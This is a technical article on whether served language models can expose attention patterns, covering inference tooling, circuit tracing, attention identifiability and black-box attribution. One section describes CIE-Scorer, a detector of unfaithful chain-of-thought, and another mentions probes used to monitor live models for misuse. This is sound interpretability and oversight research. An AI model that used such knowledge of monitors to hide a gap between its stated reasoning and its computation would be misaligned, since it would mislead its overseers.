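Both methods have acceptable overhead for a service that needs the weights. But the measurements cover only the overhead of making the weights available to other code on the GPU, where OrigaMI keeps them. Sending them to an outside user would add more overhead. The tool that Blum and colleagues use to illustrate FlashInspect reads only layers 24 to 31, and collecting weights from all 32 layers might be slower.

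OrigaMI avoids the usual conflict with CUDA graphs by including its tools in the recording. Each tool reads which requests to act on from a small table at a fixed place in memory. The software updates this table before every pass, so the tools also work when batches constantly change. Operators can switch a tool on or off in microseconds, and Blum and colleagues measured no slowdown from tools that were installed but switched off.

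Research libraries are much slower. Blum and colleagues compared OrigaMI with NNsight and TransformerLens, two libraries that researchers use to read and change the internals of open-weight models. They tested steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. Steering a single layer increased the time between tokens by 1.2% in OrigaMI, 154% in NNsight and 443% in TransformerLens.

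The two libraries in that comparison are slow because they run without CUDA graphs and were designed for flexible experiments rather than for serving customers, so the comparison does not measure how much exporting attention slows generation. A researcher studying one prompt would hardly notice the difference in speed, but a company serving thousands of users would need several times as many GPUs.

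### What a threshold removes

A list of only the large weights can mislead a circuit analyst. In the example with τ = 0.1, leaving out "Anna" changes the head's output from (1.4, 7.1) to about (0.5, 7.1). Most of the first number is lost because "Anna" has a large value vector.

A head can also spread its attention thinly. If it gives 200 tokens a weight of 0.005 each and τ is 0.01, FlashInspect saves none of these weights, even though the head may be doing something useful, such as averaging over a paragraph. The analyst would know that the missing weights add up to one, but not which tokens they belong to.

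Omitting small weights also distorts comparisons between two runs. If changing a word in the prompt lowers a weight from 0.011 to 0.009, the weight drops off the list, and a small change looks like a complete loss of attention. Attribution graphs of the kind Ameisen and colleagues build need the whole pattern, because they freeze every weight at its original value. Setting the missing weights to zero would change what the heads pass on to later layers.

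A thresholded list works better for finding heads with a strong preference, such as the name movers in GPT-2 small. An analyst could use it to choose a few heads and then recover their full patterns.

### Capturing full patterns with slower attention

DMI-Lib, which appeared in May 2026, is a general tool for copying internal values out of a running model (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*). It can capture complete attention patterns, but only without FlashAttention.

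With DMI-Lib, a researcher places markers, called hook points, in the model's code. When the model reaches one, a GPU kernel copies the value there into a reserved area of GPU memory and the model carries on. A separate program on the main processor collects the copies, labels them with the request and tokens they came from, and saves them to a database. DMI-Lib works with CUDA graphs because the copying is a GPU operation and the reserved area stays in one place. When the software reaches the end of the area, it returns to the start and overwrites copies already collected.

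The connection between the GPU and the main processor limits how much data can leave the GPU. When the reserved memory fills up, DMI-Lib either pauses the model until there is room or stops recording some requests, depending on the user's settings.

Recording most internal values slows the model only slightly. Yu and colleagues report a slowdown of 0.4% to 6.8% when processing a fixed set of prompts and about 6% when serving requests as they arrive. These figures cover values such as the residual stream, queries, keys and MLP activations, but not attention patterns, which Yu and colleagues list as inaccessible under FlashAttention and FlashInfer unless someone modifies the kernels.

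To get the patterns, they switched to eager attention. The table compares DMI-Lib with standard PyTorch hooks, which run Python code at chosen points in the model:

| Test | DMI-Lib | PyTorch hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Seven hook points per layer, no attention patterns | 0.4–6.8% slower | 34.0–59.8% slower |
| All 325 hook points, including attention patterns, prompt processing only | 575–726% slower | 807% slower |

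The second test is close to a worst case. The model produces internal values fastest during prefill, and the 325 hook points captured much more than attention, so capturing the patterns alone would have caused less slowdown. When Yu and colleagues let DMI-Lib skip some requests, the slowdown in this kind of overload fell from 692% to 56%. An analyst who cares about one conversation could accept skipped requests, because they can choose which requests the software keeps.

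The full attention patterns are easy to collect for a short prompt. Yu and colleagues ran a 17-token "John and Mary" sentence through Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model with 28 layers of 16 heads, and saved all of the attention weights, about 130,000 numbers, in a single pass. They found a head that attends from a repeated name back to its first occurrence, and another in which every token attends mostly to the first word.

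Capturing values can slightly alter the computation, because a hook point forces the GPU to write out a value that it might otherwise have kept at higher precision on the chip. On Qwen3-0.6B, most hook points left the output bit-for-bit identical, but those on queries and keys changed it slightly when the model ran in its usual 16-bit format. The differences disappeared in 32-bit format.

Yu and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the vLLM Hook plug-in and found that users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second. Ko and colleagues have since rebuilt the plug-in to work with CUDA graphs and describe the remaining slowdown in decoding as small, so the earlier result probably no longer applies.

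### Sparse and linear attention

Some newer models do not compare each query with every key, which changes what can be exported. In sparse attention, a head attends to only some of the earlier tokens. Dao and colleagues' 2022 paper included a sparse version of FlashAttention that skipped whole blocks of the attention table and ran two to four times faster than the ordinary version.

MiniMax M3, a recent model that vLLM supports, chooses which blocks to attend to as it runs. According to vLLM's documentation, a "lightning indexer" scores blocks of the KV cache, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring blocks plus a few fixed ones at the beginning and near the current token. If a 16,384-token text has 128 blocks and a head uses 16 of them, each row has 2,048 weights instead of 16,384. The other weights are exactly zero, so omitting them loses no information, whereas applying FlashInspect's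 threshold does.

But the weights then only partly explain why a head attends to some tokens and not others. If a head gives no weight to a token, the indexer may have rejected the token's block before the head could compare its query with the token's key. An analyst would need the indexer's scores as well as the attention weights. DeepSeek V4's attention also uses a compressor. Where a compressor merges several tokens into one entry, an analyst cannot assign the weight on that entry to any single token.

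Linear attention removes the weights. In its simplest form, it leaves out softmax, so the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by the dot product of the query and that value's key. The model can then reorder the calculation by multiplying each key by its value, adding the results into one table, and applying the query to that table instead of comparing it with every key.

With the original query from the "Anna lost her" example, (2, 0, 1, 0), the dot products were 4, 0 and 2, so the output is 4 × (10, 0) + 0 × (0, 10) + 2 × (2, 2) = (44, 4). The other route combines all the keys and values into a table with four rows: (20, 0), (10, 10), (4, 4) and (2, 22). Multiplying each row by the matching number in the query and adding the results gives the same output, 2 × (20, 0) + 1 × (4, 4) = (44, 4).

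That table has eight numbers whether the text has three tokens or three million, so linear attention uses little memory and compute on long texts. The model never computes a separate number for "Anna". An analyst who had saved the keys could still compute the dot products, but they would not add up to one and some could be negative. Some models, such as MiniMax-Text-01, mix linear layers with softmax layers, so even a complete export of their attention weights would cover only some of the layers.

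### Cost as an explanation for missing attention patterns

Cost is a good reason not to return attention weights by default. Few customers want them, and even a 5% loss of throughput across a large service would be expensive. On long prompts, the full patterns would be far too large to send with every reply.

The case against keeping attention weights by default is stronger than the case against offering them at all. A provider could limit the option to short prompts or selected heads, charge for it, and switch it on for individual requests, as OrigaMI does. It could also run the finished conversation through the model again with eager attention on a separate machine, leaving the live service unchanged. Because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, a single prefill over the prompt and reply would reproduce every row of attention weights, apart from small rounding differences.

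Companies already read internal values from models that serve the public. Blum and colleagues cite Google, which uses probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) to detect misuse of Gemini, and Anthropic, which has tested similar probes on real traffic. These probes show that a large commercial service can be inspected while it runs, but they need far less data than full attention patterns, and their results stay inside the company.

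The published measurements come from open-weight models on at most eight GPUs, and the FlashInspect test used a model with only 8 billion parameters. Exporting attention from the largest hosted models could be harder, since providers spread them over many more machines and use software that outsiders cannot examine. A slow, expensive export option for short prompts still looks feasible, so engineering difficulty alone does not explain why the main APIs lack one. Low demand and security concerns about exposing a model's internals probably matter too.

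## What attention patterns add to a circuit

If a provider did offer such an option, a researcher could download every attention pattern behind a reply and see where each head attended. Explaining why the heads attended there requires access to more of the model's internals.

### Fixed patterns in an attribution graph

In their attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the attention patterns and the factors the model uses to rescale its vectors. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution is an edge in the graph. "Error nodes" account for whatever the features don't reproduce, so the final output stays identical to the original model's.

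Attention weights are multiplied into the graph's edges. Suppose a feature at "Anna" has an activation of 3, and a head would pass half of that to a feature at "her" if the attention weight were 1. With an attention weight of 0.665, the edge is 3 × 0.5 × 0.665, or about 1.0. With a weight of 0.090, it would be 0.135. The graph shows the size of the edge but not what determined the attention weight. If several heads carry information between the same two features, the graph sums their contributions, so it does not show how much each head contributed.

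In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Their graph of this computation has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the three letters, but "National" has hardly any influence in it. They suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, which the graph does not show. They accept this omission for prompts where attention is not the interesting part, but write that in many other cases it makes their graphs "essentially useless".

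Tracing methods for other kinds of transformer have the same gap. For example, *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) also holds the attention weights fixed when tracing circuits in image generators.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues fill part of the gap by explaining the score that a head computes before softmax. If x is the residual stream at the query position and y the residual stream at the key position, the score is

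xᵀ W_QK y

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The score is bilinear: if y stays fixed, doubling x doubles the score, and the reverse. Kamath and colleagues write x and y as sums of features, using sparse autoencoders (small networks that split a vector into a few active features). Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

score = sum over all pairs of (activation of query feature i) × (activation of key feature j) × (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ)

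Here fᵢ and gⱼ are the directions of the two features in the residual stream. Further terms account for constants and for what the autoencoders don't capture, so the total equals the score exactly.

Take a head that processes "yellow" in a sentence about bananas, and consider its score for "banana". The numbers are invented, with activations in brackets:

| Query side | "Banana" feature (3) | "Noun" feature (1) |
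|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" feature (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Constant (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The score is 4.0, and three quarters of it comes from the interaction between the "yellow" and "banana" features. If the sentence contained "red" instead of "yellow", and the red and banana features interacted with a strength of −0.4, that term would be −2.4 and the score would be −1.4.

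Real tables are much bigger. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 terms for each pair of tokens, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

A researcher also has to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculate a "head loading" for each edge, which is the part of the edge that one head carried:

head loading = aₛ × aₜ × (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) × attentionₕ(pₛ, pₜ)

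The terms aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, and vₛ and vₜ are their directions. Oₕ and Vₕ are the output and value matrices of head h. The last factor is the head's attention weight on the source position pₛ when it processes the target position pₜ.

If the activations are 3 and 2 and the middle term is 0.4, a head's loading is about 2.3 when its attention weight is 0.95 and about 0.2 when the weight is 0.08. An API that returned attention patterns would supply only this weight, so a user would still need the features and the head's matrices to calculate the loading.

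Head loadings are hard to compute when an edge spans many layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can go through one head or bypass them all at each layer, so there are 13⁵, or about 371,000, possible routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. But this makes the effects through the MLPs nonlinear, so an edge may hold only for inputs very close to the one under study.

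### Aunt Sally, a multiple-choice question and a yellow banana

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. It showed only that the model repeated a name from the text, not how it found the right one.

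Kamath and colleagues used QK attributions to find two steps. First, some heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to the "Sally" right after it, which marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads then attend to "Sally" because they respond to name tokens in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test this, the researchers picked the heads with high loadings, about 3% to 10% of all heads. They suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of where those heads attend. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". Since the value vectors were unchanged, the experiment shows that the heads found "Sally" through those features.

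In the second case, the model had to choose the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. The original graph again had an edge from the letter "B" to the answer "B". The QK attributions showed that the responsible heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and attend more strongly when the context requires a multiple-choice answer. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature on option B and added it to option A or C, the model's answer changed. They could not work out how "1945" got its "correct answer" feature, because error nodes hid the earlier steps.

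The third case shows most clearly what a graph without attention can miss. The model outputs "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs the important inputs came from features on "banana", and the differences between those features did not explain the opposite answers. Different heads carried the information in each case. "Concordance heads" attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and "discordance heads" do so when it doesn't.

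Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the question, though most people would guess this from the model's outputs alone.

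### Softmax competition and other gaps

QK attributions explain a token's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of other tokens. In the banana example, a score of 4 gives "banana" a weight of 0.95 if its only competitor scores 1, but a weight of 0.12 if that competitor scores 6. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of all the tokens, but they have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter.

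Kamath and colleagues also found signs that heads compensate for each other. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect when they froze the patterns of all the others. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts. Another limit is that many models encode token positions inside the attention calculation, so features in the residual stream do not fully account for the attention score. They left open how the model would choose between two aunts mentioned earlier in the text.

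*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a newer method that accounts for softmax competition directly. ACC++ splits each head's W_QK into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. It measures how much each earlier component wrote along each direction and estimates how much this contributed to the final attention weight, including its effect on competing tokens. It then removes the strongest contributions one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions explain why the head attended where it did. The method needs only one run of the model and no autoencoders.

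Franco and colleagues traced circuits for up to 3,000 versions of the "Mary and John" task in each of three small models, with two name orders, 15 wordings and 100 examples of each combination. None of the models had a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by name order. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they depended mainly on the wording. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, they did not group clearly by either. So even if a circuit has been published for the same task and model, the model may have used a different one for a particular reply, and a user without internal access cannot check.

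### Why the output does not reveal the pattern

Even a user who knew a head's exact output could not always work out its attention pattern. Suppose two tokens both have the value vector (3, 1). With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the head's output is 0.9 × (3, 1) + 0.1 × (3, 1) = (3, 1), and swapping the weights gives the same output. The head attends mostly to the first token in one case and mostly to the second in the other, but everything later in the model is the same.

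Different attention patterns can produce the same output even when the tokens' values differ. Suppose three tokens have the values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). The weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give (5, 5), and so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, because the third value is halfway between the other two.

With enough tokens, this kind of substitution is nearly always possible. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that if a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries, infinitely many sets of attention weights generally give the same output, even if the weights must be positive and sum to one. The main exception is a head that puts almost all its weight on one token, because the other weights are already near zero and can't fall much further. A value vector in GPT-2 small has 64 entries, so for a 1,000-token text, one row of weights can change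 in at least 935 independent directions without changing the head's output.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of an attention pattern that has no effect on the output and studying the rest, which they called effective attention. In BERT, a Google model that reads text rather than generating it, many heads in the middle layers attend heavily to a token that separates sentences. This heavy attention disappears in the effective attention, so it apparently contributes nothing to the output of those layers.

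*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter condition than Brunner and colleagues' proof, counting an alternative pattern only if the head could produce it from its own queries and keys. Effective attention has the drawback that some of its weights can be negative, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights still form a probability distribution.

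These results all assume that the observer knows the head's output and value vectors. An API user sees only the combined result of all the heads and MLPs, as text or perhaps 20 log-probabilities per token. The largest version of StarCoder2, an open-weight model for writing code, has 1,920 heads. With 256 tokens of context, the last rows of all the heads' patterns contain 491,520 weights in total, and the full patterns contain about 63 million.

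More queries would give the user more log-probabilities, but each new prompt also produces new hidden attention patterns. These patterns all depend on the same model parameters, so their number alone does not prove that they can't be recovered. Carlini and colleagues used a model's log-probabilities to recover part of it, but only the matrix after the last attention layer.

Two attention patterns that produce the same output can produce different outputs after a token's value changes. In the first example, if the first token's value changes from (3, 1) to (5, 1) and the weights stay fixed, the output becomes (4.8, 1) with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and (3.2, 1) with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A researcher with access to the model can change the value while holding the weights fixed, but a user who edits the first word of a prompt usually changes the queries, keys and weights as well.

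### A separate graph for every generated token

A full account of a 200-token reply would need 200 attribution graphs, one for each token. The graphs depend on each other because earlier tokens affect later ones in two ways. Their text determines the vectors that enter the first layer, and the KV cache holds their keys and values from every layer, which can contain information that the text does not show. In the World War II example, the token "1945" carried a "correct answer" feature that heads at a later position used to select "B", though the text shows only a year. Generated tokens can carry information in the same way, so a word that looks like filler may hold an intermediate result that the model uses several sentences later.

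A researcher with access to the internals can separate the effect of the stored keys and values from the effect of the text. They can change the keys and values at one position, leave the text alone, and see whether the next token changes. An API user can change only the text, which also changes the stored keys and values. Resubmitting the same text doesn't help by itself, because the model computes essentially the same cache again.

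### Comparing written reasoning with circuits

Researchers call a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, unfaithful when it doesn't match how the model reached its answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, which detects unfaithful reasoning by comparing what the model wrote with its internal computation. The study also shows what tracing across many tokens requires and what it can add.

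CIE-Scorer traces only a few tokens in each sentence, because tracing every token would take too much computation. It starts with the tokens where the model's prediction was uncertain, replaces each with an alternative, and has the model regenerate the rest of the sentence. It then traces the tokens whose replacement most changes the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions. A small neural network condenses each sentence's circuit into a vector.

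To represent each sentence's meaning, CIE-Scorer also computes a second vector by averaging the model's hidden states (its residual stream) at layer 15. It links the sentences into two networks, one based on the circuits and one on the hidden states, and measures the distance between the networks. If the distance is above a threshold, it labels the reasoning unfaithful.

Shen and colleagues tested it on reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table shows how often each method agreed with the labels:

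| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Language model as judge | Best of five tests that edit the text | Tracing every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0% | 52.9% | 57.5% | Ran out of memory |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 78.0% | 61.1% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0% | 73.7% | 72.4% | 63.0% |
| HLE-Bio (biology) | 78.0% | 70.2% | 46.4% | Ran out of memory |

The judge needs only the text, and the editing tests mostly check whether the answer changes after someone adds mistakes to the reasoning, removes steps or rewords it. An API user could run both if the API showed the reasoning and accepted an edited version. CIE-Scorer does better on all four sets of questions, although it leads the judge by only 3.3 percentage points on algebra. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, is 1.4 to 10.5 points higher than the judge's.

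Selecting tokens reduced the number traced by 62% to 69% and roughly halved peak memory use. On the two sets where tracing every token was possible, it cut running time by 47% and 68%.

The results support the use of internal evidence, but they don't show that the circuits are right. CIE-Scorer learns from labels assigned by people who couldn't directly see the model's computation. Detectors also transferred poorly between algebra and other subjects in most cases. Because Shen and colleagues use Ameisen and colleagues' tracing method, which keeps attention patterns fixed, CIE-Scorer has no information about why the model attended to one earlier step and ignored another.

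### The argument over attention as an explanation

Some researchers doubt that attention weights explain much. Jain and Wallace (2019) made the best-known case for this view in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mostly studied BiLSTMs with a single attention layer on top. A BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions.

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They found that neither held consistently. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste", but another set of weights that focused on "was" gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

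In a BiLSTM tested on a large set of film reviews, the correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before attention, it was about 0.65. The correlation was probably lower in the BiLSTM because it mixes each word with its neighbours before attention, so a high weight on a word such as "waste" is partly a weight on the words around it.

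Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a trained model computes its attention weights with parts that learned to work together, so weights inserted from outside are not a real alternative. They also argued that attention can offer one explanation without being the only possible one. The film reviews in the data averaged 179 tokens, and the model reduced each review to a single number, so it was unsurprising that many sets of weights gave the same result.

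Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. This was possible, but the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. To test whether the new weights were equally informative, they used each set to guide a simple network that looked at each word separately. On film reviews, the network's F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the new ones. But on medical records about anaemia, the new weights did just as well. For some tasks, attention hardly mattered. Giving every word in a news article equal weight lowered the score from 0.964 to 0.960.

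The dispute is about treating attention weights as a list of important words. This is even riskier in a transformer, because after the first layer each position mixes information from several tokens. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT the original token usually remains the largest single contributor at its position, but its share falls in deeper layers.

Circuit tracing uses attention weights in a more limited way. A head loading is the attention weight multiplied by a measure of what the head moved, so a large weight on irrelevant information produces a small loading. Jain and Wallace's objection would apply more strongly to an API user who received only the attention patterns. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly concludes from the debate that looking at patterns cannot establish which ones matter, and that researchers therefore have to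 change the model's components and observe the effect.

### Predicting mistakes from patterns and switching off heads

Recent evidence suggests that attention patterns contain some useful information even without the rest of the circuit. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu et al., April 2026) presents AP-MAE, a model that treats attention patterns as images. AP-MAE learned to reconstruct hidden parts of patterns collected from three sizes of StarCoder2 as the models filled in missing Java code. Katzy and colleagues then used what AP-MAE had learned to sort each head's patterns into groups of similar shapes.

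They then trained a classifier to predict, from these groups alone, whether StarCoder2 had filled the gap correctly. It was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of the examples were correct. It did best when StarCoder2 had to end a line and worst on tasks such as completing pieces of quoted text.

These results show that the patterns are related to correctness, but only weakly for most tasks. The experiment also doesn't show that the patterns predict mistakes better than the model's confidence, which a user can estimate from log-probabilities if the API returns them.

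Katzy and colleagues then ranked heads by their importance to the classifier, set the output of the top-ranked ones to zero, and tested the model on 1,000 gaps it had filled correctly and 1,000 it had got wrong. For line endings, switching off a small number of heads in the largest model produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers, or 13.6% of the 2,000 cases. Once they had switched off a few hundred heads, every answer that had been correct became wrong, and no wrong answer became correct. Switching off random heads caused a more gradual decline in performance.

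Some heads had patterns associated with correct answers and others had patterns associated with mistakes, but switching off a few of either kind improved the results. The classifier could not have shown this, and someone who had read only the patterns would probably have expected the heads associated with correct answers to be worth keeping. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that removing a few heads settles the competition, but they have not tested this.

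Setting a head's output to zero is also an imprecise test, because it removes both the attention pattern and the information the head moved. Kamath and colleagues' banana experiment was more precise because they changed only the inputs that determine where the heads attend. An API that returned attention patterns would allow Katzy and colleagues' first experiment, but not the zeroing or the banana experiment. AP-MAE might still help a researcher who has full access to a model choose which of 1,920 heads to examine first. Katzy and colleagues tested it only on Java code with 256 tokens of context, and they describe it as a way to find patterns rather than explain them.

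### Retraining a model to use fewer attention weights

Full patterns are hard to interpret partly because so many heads contribute a little. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of contributions by retraining existing models. They added a gate to every pair of tokens in every head, which sets the attention weight to exactly zero when closed and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction error close to its original level.

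They retrained GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Only 0.22% of the gates stayed open in GPT-2 small and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. Prediction error rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 small and from 2.25 to 2.29 in OLMo-7B. In GPT-2 small, this is far less than one open gate per head for each token, so at most positions a head moves no information.

The circuits became much smaller. In one test, the model had to copy the next letter of a repeated sequence. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 small and 9 in the sparse version to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

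Across ten attribution graphs from GPT-2 small, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of an edge. Analysing one graph took several minutes instead of several hours, because the software can skip pairs with closed gates, which contribute nothing.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer "small". In the original model, it took more than forty heads to carry that share. The keys of the five heads depended on features for both "opposite" and "large". Kamath and colleagues had found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a French prompt about the opposite of "petit". The two models differ greatly in size and training, so the similarity is some evidence that the mechanism is not specific to one of them.

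These smaller circuits were found in the retrained models, and the original models may work differently even though their prediction errors are similar. Retraining may have replaced a complicated mechanism in GPT-2 small with a simpler one. Draye and colleagues did not build attribution graphs for OLMo-7B because training the necessary features would have cost too much. A company could use their method to make its model's attention patterns smaller and easier to read, but the patterns would explain the replies users receive only if the company served them the sparse model.

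## Tracing influence by changing the input and sampling again

A user who can only send text to a model can still experiment on it by deleting, replacing or reordering parts of the prompt and measuring how the output changes. If removing a sentence changes the answer, that sentence influenced the answer by some route through the model. Researchers call a score for this influence an attribution.

### Log-odds from two log-probabilities

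The simplest case is a question that the model answers with one token, such as "yes" or "no". If the API returns log-probabilities for both tokens, the user can subtract one from the other to get the log-odds. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) shows how this difference relates to the model's last internal vector.

Let z be the residual stream at the newest position after the last layer and a final rescaling, and let u_t be the column of the last matrix that produces the logit for token t. The logit is the dot product z · u_t, and softmax gives

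log P(t) = z · u_t − C

where C is the logarithm of the softmax total over the whole vocabulary. A user who sees 20 log-probabilities can't work out C. But C is the same for every token, so it cancels:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = (z · u_yes − C) − (z · u_no − C) = z · (u_yes − u_no)

Suppose the prompt describes a shop and asks whether it opens on Sundays. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, so the log-odds of "yes" are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The user deletes the sentence "My neighbour shops there at weekends", and both probabilities become 0.5. The log-odds fall to ln(0.5/0.5), or 0, and the sentence's attribution is the size of that drop, 1.39.

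Log-odds also show effects that look tiny as probabilities. If the model already assigned "yes" a probability of 98%, a sentence with the same attribution would raise it only to 99.5%.

A sentence can affect the model and still have an attribution of zero. Deleting the sentence changes z, but the attribution measures only the part of that change along u_yes − u_no. If that direction is (1, 0) and the deletion changes z by (0, 5), the log-odds stay the same despite the large change in z.

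### Counting answers without log-probabilities

Without log-probabilities, the user has to send each version of the prompt many times and count the answers. With 100 samples per version, the standard error of a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.064

The 95% confidence interval for the fall therefore runs from about 0.17 to 0.43, or from about 0.8 to 2.0 in log-odds. This is precise enough to show that the sentence matters, but not to rank it against another sentence of similar importance.

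Detecting a small effect takes many more samples. The user needs about 560 samples per version for a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 to be twice its standard error.

Testing every sentence in a 40-sentence context requires 41 versions of the prompt: the full one and one without each sentence. If the API returns log-probabilities, this takes 41 calls. Drawing 100 samples per version instead takes 4,100, and reliably detecting five-point changes would take about 23,000. At the usual 5% significance level, about two of 40 irrelevant sentences would appear to matter by chance, so promising sentences need retesting with new samples.

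Fewer samples may be enough if only the ranking of the probabilities matters. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimates next-token probabilities from up to 16 samples per text and reports that their ranking correlates highly with the true ranking. But it compares a very large number of texts, so errors on individual texts matter less than they would in a study of one prompt.

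### Scoring longer replies

Log-probabilities are harder to use when replies are longer. Suppose the original reply was "It opens at nine", but after the user deletes part of the prompt, the model writes "I don't know". The API returns log-probabilities only for the new reply. To find how likely the old reply has become, the user needs to supply it and get the log-probability of each of its tokens, given the edited prompt and the reply's earlier tokens. The sum is the log-probability of the whole reply.

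People who run open-weight models can compute this easily, but hosted APIs often don't allow it. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that some closed APIs give log-probabilities for generated tokens but not for supplied text. It instead showed GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a proposed action, asked whether the context supported it, and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Removing irrelevant or invalid context moved the log-odds by about 1.4 on average for GPT-4o and by about 3 or more for GPT-4o-mini. But judging a proposed action is a different task from choosing one, so the model may rely on different parts of the context.

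If an API lets users write the start of the answer and returns log-probabilities, they can score a reply one token at a time. For each token, they supply the reply up to that point, request one more token, and look for the original in the list of likely ones. A 200-token reply takes 200 calls for each version of the prompt, and the method fails whenever the original token isn't on the list. The method isn't available with Claude Fable 5.2 or, judging by Google's migration advice, Gemini 4.

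Some services have apparently been more permissive. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures how likely a response is under shortened contexts, using commercial APIs that return only token log-probabilities.

If the API returns only text, the researcher has to generate a new reply to each edited prompt and compare it with the original reply. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores how well the new reply preserves the content of a chosen sentence. The result depends partly on how the researcher measures similarity. The study doesn't use the similarity of sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), a common measure, for this score because it later uses that measure to judge the explanations.

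### Removing one part at a time

Testing each part of the context by removing it alone is called leave-one-out attribution. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a source sᵢ, such as a sentence, as

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

where R is the original reply, Q the question and C the context. They also describe ways to reduce the cost. One is to test whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the most important ones. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and for Llama 3.1 70B the two had a correlation of 0.97.

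An API user can also test paragraphs first, then the sentences in the best ones. If the 40 sentences form eight paragraphs of five, the first stage needs nine versions of the prompt. Keeping the best two paragraphs leaves ten sentences, which need 11 more versions, for a total of 20 instead of 41. Liu and colleagues achieved speedups of more than 300 times by also reusing the KV cache and substituting a smaller model for the one under study, which requires more than ordinary API access.

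Leave-one-out attribution works badly when sentences overlap. If two sentences both give the shop's opening hours, deleting either one may change nothing, so both get a score near zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by measuring how much the result changes when a sentence is added to the prompt, averaged over every order in which the sentences could be added.
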